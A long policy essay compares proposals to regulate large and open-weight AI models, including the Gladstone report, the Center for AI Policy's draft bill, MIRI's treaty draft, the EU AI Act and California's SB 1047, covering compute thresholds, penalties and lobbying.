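One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of AI catastrophe seriously, argued for setting the compute threshold this low in a comment on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). The reader reasoned that training methods improve and regulators seldom tighten a threshold once they have set it, so they should choose one that looks absurdly strict at first, perhaps strict enough to exclude GPT-4. Another reader replied that a legal limit on computing operations would push researchers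 to get more out of each one, making the count a poorer measure of danger. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a low compute threshold would be burdensome from the start and would not stay useful for very long.

### Criminal penalties in the Gladstone report

Two documents that did mention criminal penalties appeared within three months of the essay. The first came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI. The State Department had commissioned it in November 2022 for $250,000, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* (2024). The department did not adopt the conclusions, and a notice on the first page says they are the authors' own.

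Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, proposed a Frontier AI Systems Administration to make rules and grant licences. Under their proposal, Congress would also create a "criminal and civil liability regime", which could settle who was culpable for accidents and weaponisation "across all levels of the AI supply chain". That phrase is broad enough to cover anyone who hosts or fine-tunes a model, as well as its original developer. They also warned that "open-access" models were especially prone to spread.

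The full report was more explicit about open release. According to TIME, the report recommended that the authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail time as a possible punishment, but it did not draft an offence. Mowshowitz summarised the passage on criminal liability as mainly about developers who defied an order to stop or breached the conditions of a licence. He thought it reasonable to treat these as felonies if the danger was human extinction, but found "the conditions" too vague.

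How many models the offence would cover depended on the thresholds, and the report included a worked example with four tiers:

| Tier | Example threshold | Treatment | Models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ operations | Largely free | Llama 2 7B |
| 2 | 10²³ | Some duties, including a check of the MMLU score | Llama 2 70B |
| 3 | 10²⁴, or 70% on MMLU | Licence, with the weights kept secure | Falcon 180B, the best fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 |
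| 4 | 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now | GPT-4, by an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Harris and colleagues called a leak of tier 3 weights "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". On these numbers, anyone who published the weights of a new model like Falcon would have deliberately caused such an event. GPT-4 would have been in the forbidden tier, although TIME understood the example differently, with the ban starting just above GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the figure that would settle which reading is right, but under either one the company could not have trained a much larger successor.

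Someone from Gladstone replied under Mowshowitz's post that the thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". The report had said so in several places, and Gladstone wanted the new agency to choose its own figures because any number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction, but added that people would treat such numbers as a proposal anyway, and that it would be better to use examples one would actually pick. The correction rebuts the charge that Gladstone had formally asked for a ban on Falcon, but the advice to consider outlawing publication would apply at whatever threshold the agency chose.

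Mowshowitz supported the structure but thought the numbers were unworkable. He would have started the controls on weights at 10²⁵ operations at the very lowest, and more realistically at 10²⁶, and banned training outright only at 10²⁷ or above. He objected to the lower figures partly because he did not want to give existing models a permanent monopoly or force companies to withdraw them. A ban on training beyond GPT-4 that left GPT-4 on sale would protect OpenAI from new competitors, even though it would also stop OpenAI's own research.

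Gladstone knew that its advice on open models would be unpopular. Edouard Harris, its chief technology officer, told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the company had spent a lot of time looking for an alternative. It was persuaded by how cheaply users can remove an open model's safeguards. Harris said that if a released model later turned out to be dangerous, "all you can do is just take the damage".

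Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had some sympathy with this, but wondered whether an American ban would send open-source developers to Europe. His objection is stronger now that the best open models are Chinese.

The closed laboratories are unlikely to have been behind the Gladstone plan. Harris and colleagues accused them of neglecting safety and security under competitive pressure, and proposed limits that would have stopped the laboratories' main line of work. Edouard Harris and his brother Jeremie had once run a start-up in Y Combinator, a programme for new companies that Altman then headed, but this is a weak connection. The brothers did have their own interest in the plan, since it called for more education of officials and their company sells technical briefings to officials. The third author, Mark Beall, had left the company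 to start a super PAC that would campaign for AI safety laws.

The administration did not take up the plan's ban on large training runs, as Allen had predicted, and Congress never created the agency.

### The Center for AI Policy's draft bill

The second document was a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Center for AI Policy announced on 9 April 2024 for any member of Congress who wished to use it. Its proposed agency had the same name as Gladstone's. Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the bill as corresponding to the part of Gladstone's plan on an agency and liability, but notes that the group did not agree with every suggestion in Gladstone's report.

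According to Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024), the bill would initially have classed a model as low-concern, and exempted it from all restrictions, if it had used "less than 10^24 FLOP during its final training run". Llama 2 would therefore have been exempt. A model at or above that figure would have been of medium concern, and its developer would have had to register the training plan, test the model every month, and stop and report if it reached 80% on any of certain benchmarks. Meta released Llama 3 70B nine days after the bill was announced. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens had taken 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a similar model would have been of at least medium concern under the bill.

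A high-concern model was one with a capability that could pose major security risks, or one "at or very near the frontier of AI development". Its developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The developer would have to apply again if the model, or the set of people using it, changed substantially. Three of the agency's judges, chosen at random, would assess each application within 60 days.

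The bill required a licence for high-concern models, which in practice came very close to a ban on releasing them openly. It did not explicitly forbid open release. It directed the agency to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that an open model might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market", and it ruled out automatic decisions. But the judges had to consider whether the developer could trace the model's use, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent risky modifications, monitor it and shut it down, and whether access to the weights was limited to people with permits. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model would fail five of the eight original considerations for deployment. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period", and, as a supporter of such rules, he thought this was the correct result.

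The criminal provisions had two levels:

| Offence | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Felony | 10 to 25 years in prison | Ignoring an emergency order; training after the agency has refused a permit; knowingly breaking a permit's conditions; knowingly making false statements in an application |
| Misdemeanour | 6 months to a year, plus fines | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit; recklessness that leads to a breach of the requirements; submitting a knowingly misleading application; sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny |

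The felonies were aimed at people who defied the agency or lied to it. The first misdemeanour could have applied to many more people, because "using or improving" a model is what ordinary users of open weights do. If someone had published a high-concern model without permission, a person who downloaded and fine-tuned it could have faced up to a year in jail. Mowshowitz noticed that the penalties gave developers an odd incentive not to apply for a permit, since going ahead after a refusal risked at least ten years in prison, while never applying risked only a misdemeanour.

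The bill also had a grandfather clause for existing systems, a change from 2023, when the Center for AI Policy had wanted to regulate Llama 2 after its release. Anyone who substantially modified an existing model might still have had to ask whether the result was a new system that needed its own permits.

Open developers would also face strict civil liability for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove carelessness, and a court could make any one of several responsible parties pay the whole sum. The bill expressly ruled out open-source release as a defence. In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier AI work altogether for up to a year without the consent of Congress.

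Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected on First Amendment grounds, calling the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson, writing for the magazine *Reason*, claimed that it would regulate harmless systems such as weather models and force every open-source project to track its users. The Center for AI Policy replied in its *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that weather models were exempt, that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that regulators would have to avoid putting open approaches at a disadvantage. Chilson's claim about "every" project was too broad, since low-concern models faced no restrictions. It was closer to the truth for high-concern models, because waiving the fee would not have helped a developer who could not say who was using the model.

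Parts of the bill might have helped incumbents. The judges were to consider an applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, and Mowshowitz feared that this discretion could shut out newcomers or be used to punish a company the government disliked. The bill did try to prevent industry capture of the agency's officials, by barring from senior posts anyone who owned AI shares or had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, argued that private AI companies lacked the right incentives to deal with the risk, which suggests that the group was not a front for them.

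No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill when it appeared, according to a Politico Pro passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The proposed prison terms for releasing or using open models were part of a complete legal text that had not been introduced in either chamber.

### What the groups ask for now

The Center for AI Policy set a much higher threshold in its next proposal, the Responsible AI Act, which it announced in April 2025 (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The bill exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at under $6 million. The bill would therefore have exempted R1, the open model that had just alarmed Washington, and the burden would have fallen on the largest American companies. Developers above the threshold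 would still have needed an independent audit and a permit before deployment. The group ran out of money and closed later that year.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm later co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which initially set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the threshold in the 2023 comment.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, published a draft international agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and have governments monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would also track AI chips and stop research that brought superintelligence closer.

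Repeating the training of Llama 2 70B would stay under MIRI's ceiling, but repeating that of Falcon 180B would not. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the limit. The ceiling is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, so it applies to future training and would not require people to delete models they have already downloaded. Open models would still stop improving in any way that needed large training runs, because those runs would be illegal.

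The same ceiling would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would have to give up their next generation of products. They could perhaps keep selling their current products with less fear of new competitors, but a company that wanted protection from open models would be unlikely to choose a treaty that also ended its own progress. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

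Most other safety groups have avoided the subject. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a summer 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an insider who shares the movement's fear of superintelligence described most safety organisations as "quietly neutral" and knew of none that had made open weights the centre of its campaigning. According to the post, a few had proposed policies that open models could not survive, but they regarded this as collateral damage. That description fits MIRI's treaty well but fits The Future Society's 2023 paper rather badly, since that paper attacked the release of Llama by name.

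The author's case for neutrality is mostly tactical. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, which would give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Criminals will probably use open models for hacking, but governments react quickly once people have been hurt, and they would ban the models long before the damage became unbearable. Biological attacks are more frightening, but most past attempts by terrorists killed nobody, and the author expects AI to make such attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more so. The author therefore argues that safety groups should save their political strength for the danger of AI escaping human control, which might give no warning at all. The author concedes that, because bioterrorism is rare and AI improves fast, a very large attack might come without a small one first.

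The post also advises safety groups to admit openly when a policy they favour would harm open models, and not to treat that harm as a selling point. Such openness would answer one of 1a3orn's complaints, that the groups had explained their plans to officials while the people who used the models knew nothing about those plans.

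## The European Union's AI Act and its exemption for open models

None of the American proposals of 2023 and early 2024 became law, but the European Union adopted binding rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers have a set of duties but don't need a licence before release. Open developers are exempt from some of these duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

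### What an open release must still do

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language. The Center for AI Safety had proposed the same figure in 2023, but in Europe crossing it mostly brings paperwork. *Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, sets out four duties:

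- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of having their work used
- publish a summary of the content used for training

An open release is exempt from the first two obligations. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that open developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains.

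To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model. This is easier to satisfy than the Open Source Initiative's definition because the training data can stay secret. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are stricter about money. A developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, or by collecting personal data in exchange for access unless the data serve only security purposes (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Posting a model on a site such as Hugging Face does not by itself count as making money from it.

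The guidelines also rule out licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires firms with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, so Llama is open-weight but not exempt. DeepSeek's R1 has a very permissive licence and can qualify.

### The threshold for systemic risk

A model loses the exemption entirely if it poses systemic risk. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total poses such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold, which it is now reviewing. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that developers may contest the presumption.

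Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is at a third of the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a leading open model of July 2025, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, using 32 billion of its weights for each, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold thus covered an American open model of 2024 but not stronger Chinese ones of 2025, which took less computation to train. The Commission could still designate such models individually.

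A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. According to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, early notice is especially important for planned open releases, because compliance measures may be harder to take after release.

### Duties that are hard to meet after release

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties for models with systemic risk. The developer of an open model can do much of the work these duties require before releasing the model, but not all of it.

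| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Feasible, and testers can also fine-tune it as an attacker would | Still feasible, but too late to prevent release |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Feasible, for example by filtering the training data | Hard, since users can remove safeguards and ignore updates |
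| Track, report and deal with serious incidents | Little to track | Hard, since the developer cannot see private use |
| Protect the model against theft | Feasible | Pointless for weights that anyone can download |

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that the Commission published in July 2025, resolves some of this. Its security measures apply only until the developer publishes the weights. It suggests monitoring methods such as watching software repositories and public forums, which the developer of an open model can do, though these methods will miss criminals who don't make their activity public.

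Reducing risk is the harder problem. The code calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. If a model is acceptably safe only because it refuses dangerous requests, an open release would probably fail this test. A developer who can show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge has a much better case. The Act therefore in effect bans only open models whose safety depends on safeguards that users can remove, and the Commission has not yet publicly decided such a case.

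The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A recall of an open model would not reach copies on private computers. The Act does not require developers to be able to retrieve every copy of a model before they release it. The Future Society had wanted such a requirement in 2023 for models far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

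### People who modify a model

Someone who fine-tunes an open model rarely becomes responsible for it under these rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for responsibility at one third of the original model's training compute, and even above it a modifier's duties are limited. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

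Training Dolphin, the uncensored version of Qwen 2, took roughly a thousandth of the computing that would give its creators duties under this part of the Act. The high threshold protects the thousands of people who adapt open models for harmless purposes. But somebody who removes a model's safeguards will almost never have these duties either, because the Commission measures how much computing a change took, not what it did. The original developer has to anticipate such changes, and the police have to deal with any crimes that follow.

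### Fines and enforcement

The Act has no prison terms for model developers. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The €15 million ceiling applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, which includes most start-ups. For Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine.

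The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025, including R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines do not require them to retrain those models where that is impossible. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the enforcement powers over general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini.

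The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that she wanted to know how laboratories stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, and that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

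In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The incidents that prompted the Commission's toughest public warnings therefore involved closed models. By November it had announced no fine or recall, and The Future Society and other groups were urging it to go as far as removing models from the market if developers did not comply.

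### The lobbying of 2023

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and barely mentioned general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a "foundation model", its term for large general models. The duties expressly covered models released under open-source licences.

OpenAI had already been lobbying for lighter rules. That month TIME published a white paper, obtained from the Commission through a freedom-of-information request, that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." TIME reported no request in the paper to restrict open models. In May 2023, about a week after proposing licensing to the Senate, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

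TIME reported that Google and Microsoft had also told EU officials that the strictest requirements should fall on companies applying AI to risky tasks, not on those building general-purpose models. Jeremy Howard wanted much the same division for the sake of open models. The large American companies had plenty of access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with companies or trade associations.

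Open developers also lobbied on their own behalf. Stability AI, a British company known for its open image model, proposed amendments in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, arguing that open models would make Europe less dependent on others for essential infrastructure. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others asked for lighter rules for open development. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was also one of the largest sellers of access to closed models.

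The main pressure for duties on developers came from groups such as the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, which campaigned to bring general-purpose models into the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The incumbents publicly opposed the groups' central demand, although Yandle's theory predicts that they would support such groups, at least quietly. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI or Google used the Act to get rid of open rivals. The companies may have said other things in private, but the disclosed documents suggest they wanted less regulation of themselves.

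### Mistral, France and Microsoft

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in spring 2023 by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, released its first model that September for anyone to download. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models.

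In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Their opposition nearly stopped the Act from passing. The December compromise kept binding duties, but exempted open models from some of them and set the threshold for the rest at 10²⁵ training operations. Falcon 180B had used less than half that. President Macron still complained that Europe was regulating more strictly than its competitors.

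Days after the deal, Mistral announced a funding round led by Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would sell Mistral's new closed model, Mistral Large, through its cloud service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the Act, told reporters that the story of a European champion seemed to have been a front for big technology companies.

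No published document shows that Microsoft directed Mistral's campaign, though the timing made the suspicion reasonable. Mistral had its own reasons for wanting fewer rules, and France wanted a national AI company whether or not its models were open. Mistral did not give up openness, since it released Mistral Large 3 for free download and commercial use in December 2025. The episode shows that a company can invoke openness while it lobbies and then sell a closed model a few months later. The exemption Mistral helped to win applies only to models released on open terms, so Mistral Large did not benefit from it. The high compute threshold, however, helped both open and closed developers.

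### Meta's refusal and models withheld from Europe

The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code is a convenient way to show compliance, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in summer 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

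Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, but Kaplan did not claim that the code treated open models unfairly, and a closed developer could have raised the same objections.

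Meta had also withheld open models from Europe before the AI Act's rules applied to them. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its specific concern was whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts, not the AI Act. The Llama 3.2 licence, released that September, did not grant people and companies based in the EU any rights to the multimodal versions, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. The text-only versions remained available. Llama 4 had a similar restriction in 2025.

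The Chinese company Tencent excludes the EU from the licences of several of its open Hunyuan models, without giving a reason in the licence. Such clauses are easy to evade because anyone who finds a copy of the files can download them, but they do shift legal responsibility. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the European market and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company takes on the developer's duties.

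## California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came closer to becoming law than any earlier American proposal on the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill required no licence, and the only provision that could have led to prison was a perjury clause, which Wiener removed before the final votes. Opponents nevertheless told founders that the bill could send developers to jail and end open models.

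### What the final text required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model, with its own responsible developer, if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation counts, but not the dollar amounts.

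In 2024 the two main conditions nearly coincided. Nvidia's H100, then the standard training chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the threshold corresponds to:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. As computing became cheaper, such a run would have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered it.

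Developers had to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill partly tested for marginal risk, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was narrow, since a developer could not argue that another covered model already provided the same information.

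The bill required the developer to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan before training. Before release, the developer had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. An open developer could meet all these requirements. The provision that mattered most for open models was a ban on releasing any covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, directly or through its derivatives.

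The state's attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a $140 million training run, the penalty for a first violation could reach $14 million. The penalty applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### Whether any public model was covered

No model on the market in the summer of 2024 is known to have met the bill's thresholds. Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had used 10²⁶ operations. Three weeks later Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which had used more training compute than any other open model at the time, but less than 40% of that figure.

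The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold: Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and probably GPT-4. But it used the figure of 3 × 10²⁵, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three was a fine-tuned version of a covered model. The bill would also not have covered DeepSeek-V3, which was released that December and was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute set as the main threshold.

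### The claim that developers could go to jail

Until August, the bill required a senior company officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison. Y Combinator, the start-up programme, told founders that developers risked jail merely for failing to foresee misuse of their products.

That was wrong. Wiener answered that perjury requires an intentional lie, so neither a good-faith mistake nor a harm caused by the model would qualify. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) supported this reading and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often. The clause applied only to the executive who signed, not to programmers or people who downloaded a model.

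Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that the officer would have to swear to estimates, such as how likely the safety plan was to fail, and might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. The firm expected lawyers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless and cost start-ups more than large companies. This is a reasonable objection to a perjury clause, though a start-up would have had nothing to certify until it spent over $100 million on one model.

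Wiener also misdescribed his bill when he told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. The 3 July version still allowed civil penalties for violations that had harmed nobody.

### What the amendments changed for open models

| Provision | 16 April | 3 July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations, or performance like that of a 2024 model above that count | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | As in July |
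| Copies that others fine-tune | Original developer stays responsible | Fine-tuner takes over at 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Fine-tuner takes over at that count and $10 million |
| Shutdown duty | Copies in the possession of "a person" | "A covered model", plus derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
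| Annual certificate | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Deletion of the model by court order | Named as a remedy | Named as a remedy | Not named |

The California Legislature's April text of SB 1047 came close to a de facto ban on open models with dangerous capabilities. It required safeguards to stop anyone from using such a model, or making a derivative of it, to cause critical harm. Developers also had to keep reviewing their safeguards so that users could not "remove or bypass" them, which nobody can ensure once the weights are public. A developer could avoid these duties by showing that the model lacked any hazardous capability, even after fine-tuning. Developers could therefore still release harmless models openly, but not models that were safe only because they refused harmful requests.

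The April version also made the original developer responsible for a derivative no matter how much someone else had changed it. In June Wiener proposed transferring responsibility once the new training exceeded 25% of the original compute, and the July text replaced that percentage with a fixed amount of compute. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could lower. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person who spent less than that on fine-tuning a covered model had no obligations. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which sponsored the bill, so his account is partisan, but the bill's text supports it.

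The shutdown clause took longest to settle. A June amendment exempted models under licences that the owner did not grant at its own discretion, which describes the usual open licence (MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*). The California Legislature's July text dropped that wording and defined shutdown as stopping "a covered model", without saying whose. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that the duty extended to copies outside the developer's control. The better reading was that it did not, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and the duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled. But a company planning to spend $100 million would not want to rely on that inference, and in August Wiener added the words "controlled by a developer".

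### The dispute over release and deployment

Howard proposed renaming the "covered model" a "covered system" and counting the compute of every model inside it, so that the bill would regulate deployment instead of release. A regulator could then require tests of the whole system, human oversight, and monitoring of inputs and outputs. These rules would also apply to systems that a company used only internally. Howard doubted that the bill would cover many large models, because its definition of an AI model applied to machinery that can "influence physical or virtual environments", whereas a freshly trained language model only predicts words. He later reported that Assembly committee staff had told him the definition was originally meant for systems.

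Andrew Ng made a similar argument by comparing AI models to electric motors, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. The comparison is fair for most uses of AI, but a motor does not help its buyer design the bomb, and the bill's supporters feared that AI models would give that kind of help.

On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will type a ransom note with it, an example that doesn't fit a bill limited to mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. They objected more specifically that developers had to identify tests sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives that other people had yet to make. They also warned that start-ups and universities would soon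 pass the compute threshold, though the $100 million condition largely addressed this concern. They praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster and offered to help improve the text.

A week later Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The amendments also clarified that a developer was responsible only if its model had materially enabled the harm. Wiener generally responded that the bill added little new liability, because anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer.

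Mozilla still objected when the bill passed, and the trade association CCIA (2024) told Newsom that the risk of liability would still prevent companies from open-sourcing large models. This fear had some basis, as Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might therefore find it careless to release a dangerous one. But the final text was unclear on this kind of tampering. Its definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a literal reading excluded cheaply altered copies. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a court could still have held that the original model had enabled the harm.

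By August, SB 1047 no longer contained a condition that every open release would fail. A developer could publish a covered model if it had good evidence that the model would not add much to the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious people used it. Publishing without such evidence would have carried a serious legal risk, which supporters considered the purpose of the bill.

### Who supported and opposed it

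Calvin's organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. The fund's parent had received millions of dollars from the foundation Open Philanthropy. On 7 August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

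Most of their employers disagreed. In June Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Google and Microsoft, which mainly sold closed models, also sent lengthy letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, ThePrint reported.

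Unlike the other large laboratories, Anthropic offered on 23 July to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It asked, among other things, that the state not be allowed to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of what it asked for. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Brookings judged that the change Anthropic had requested made the bill significantly less protective.

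Elon Musk wrote on X on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was building one of the world's largest training clusters, so the bill would probably have covered its next models. The company had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March.

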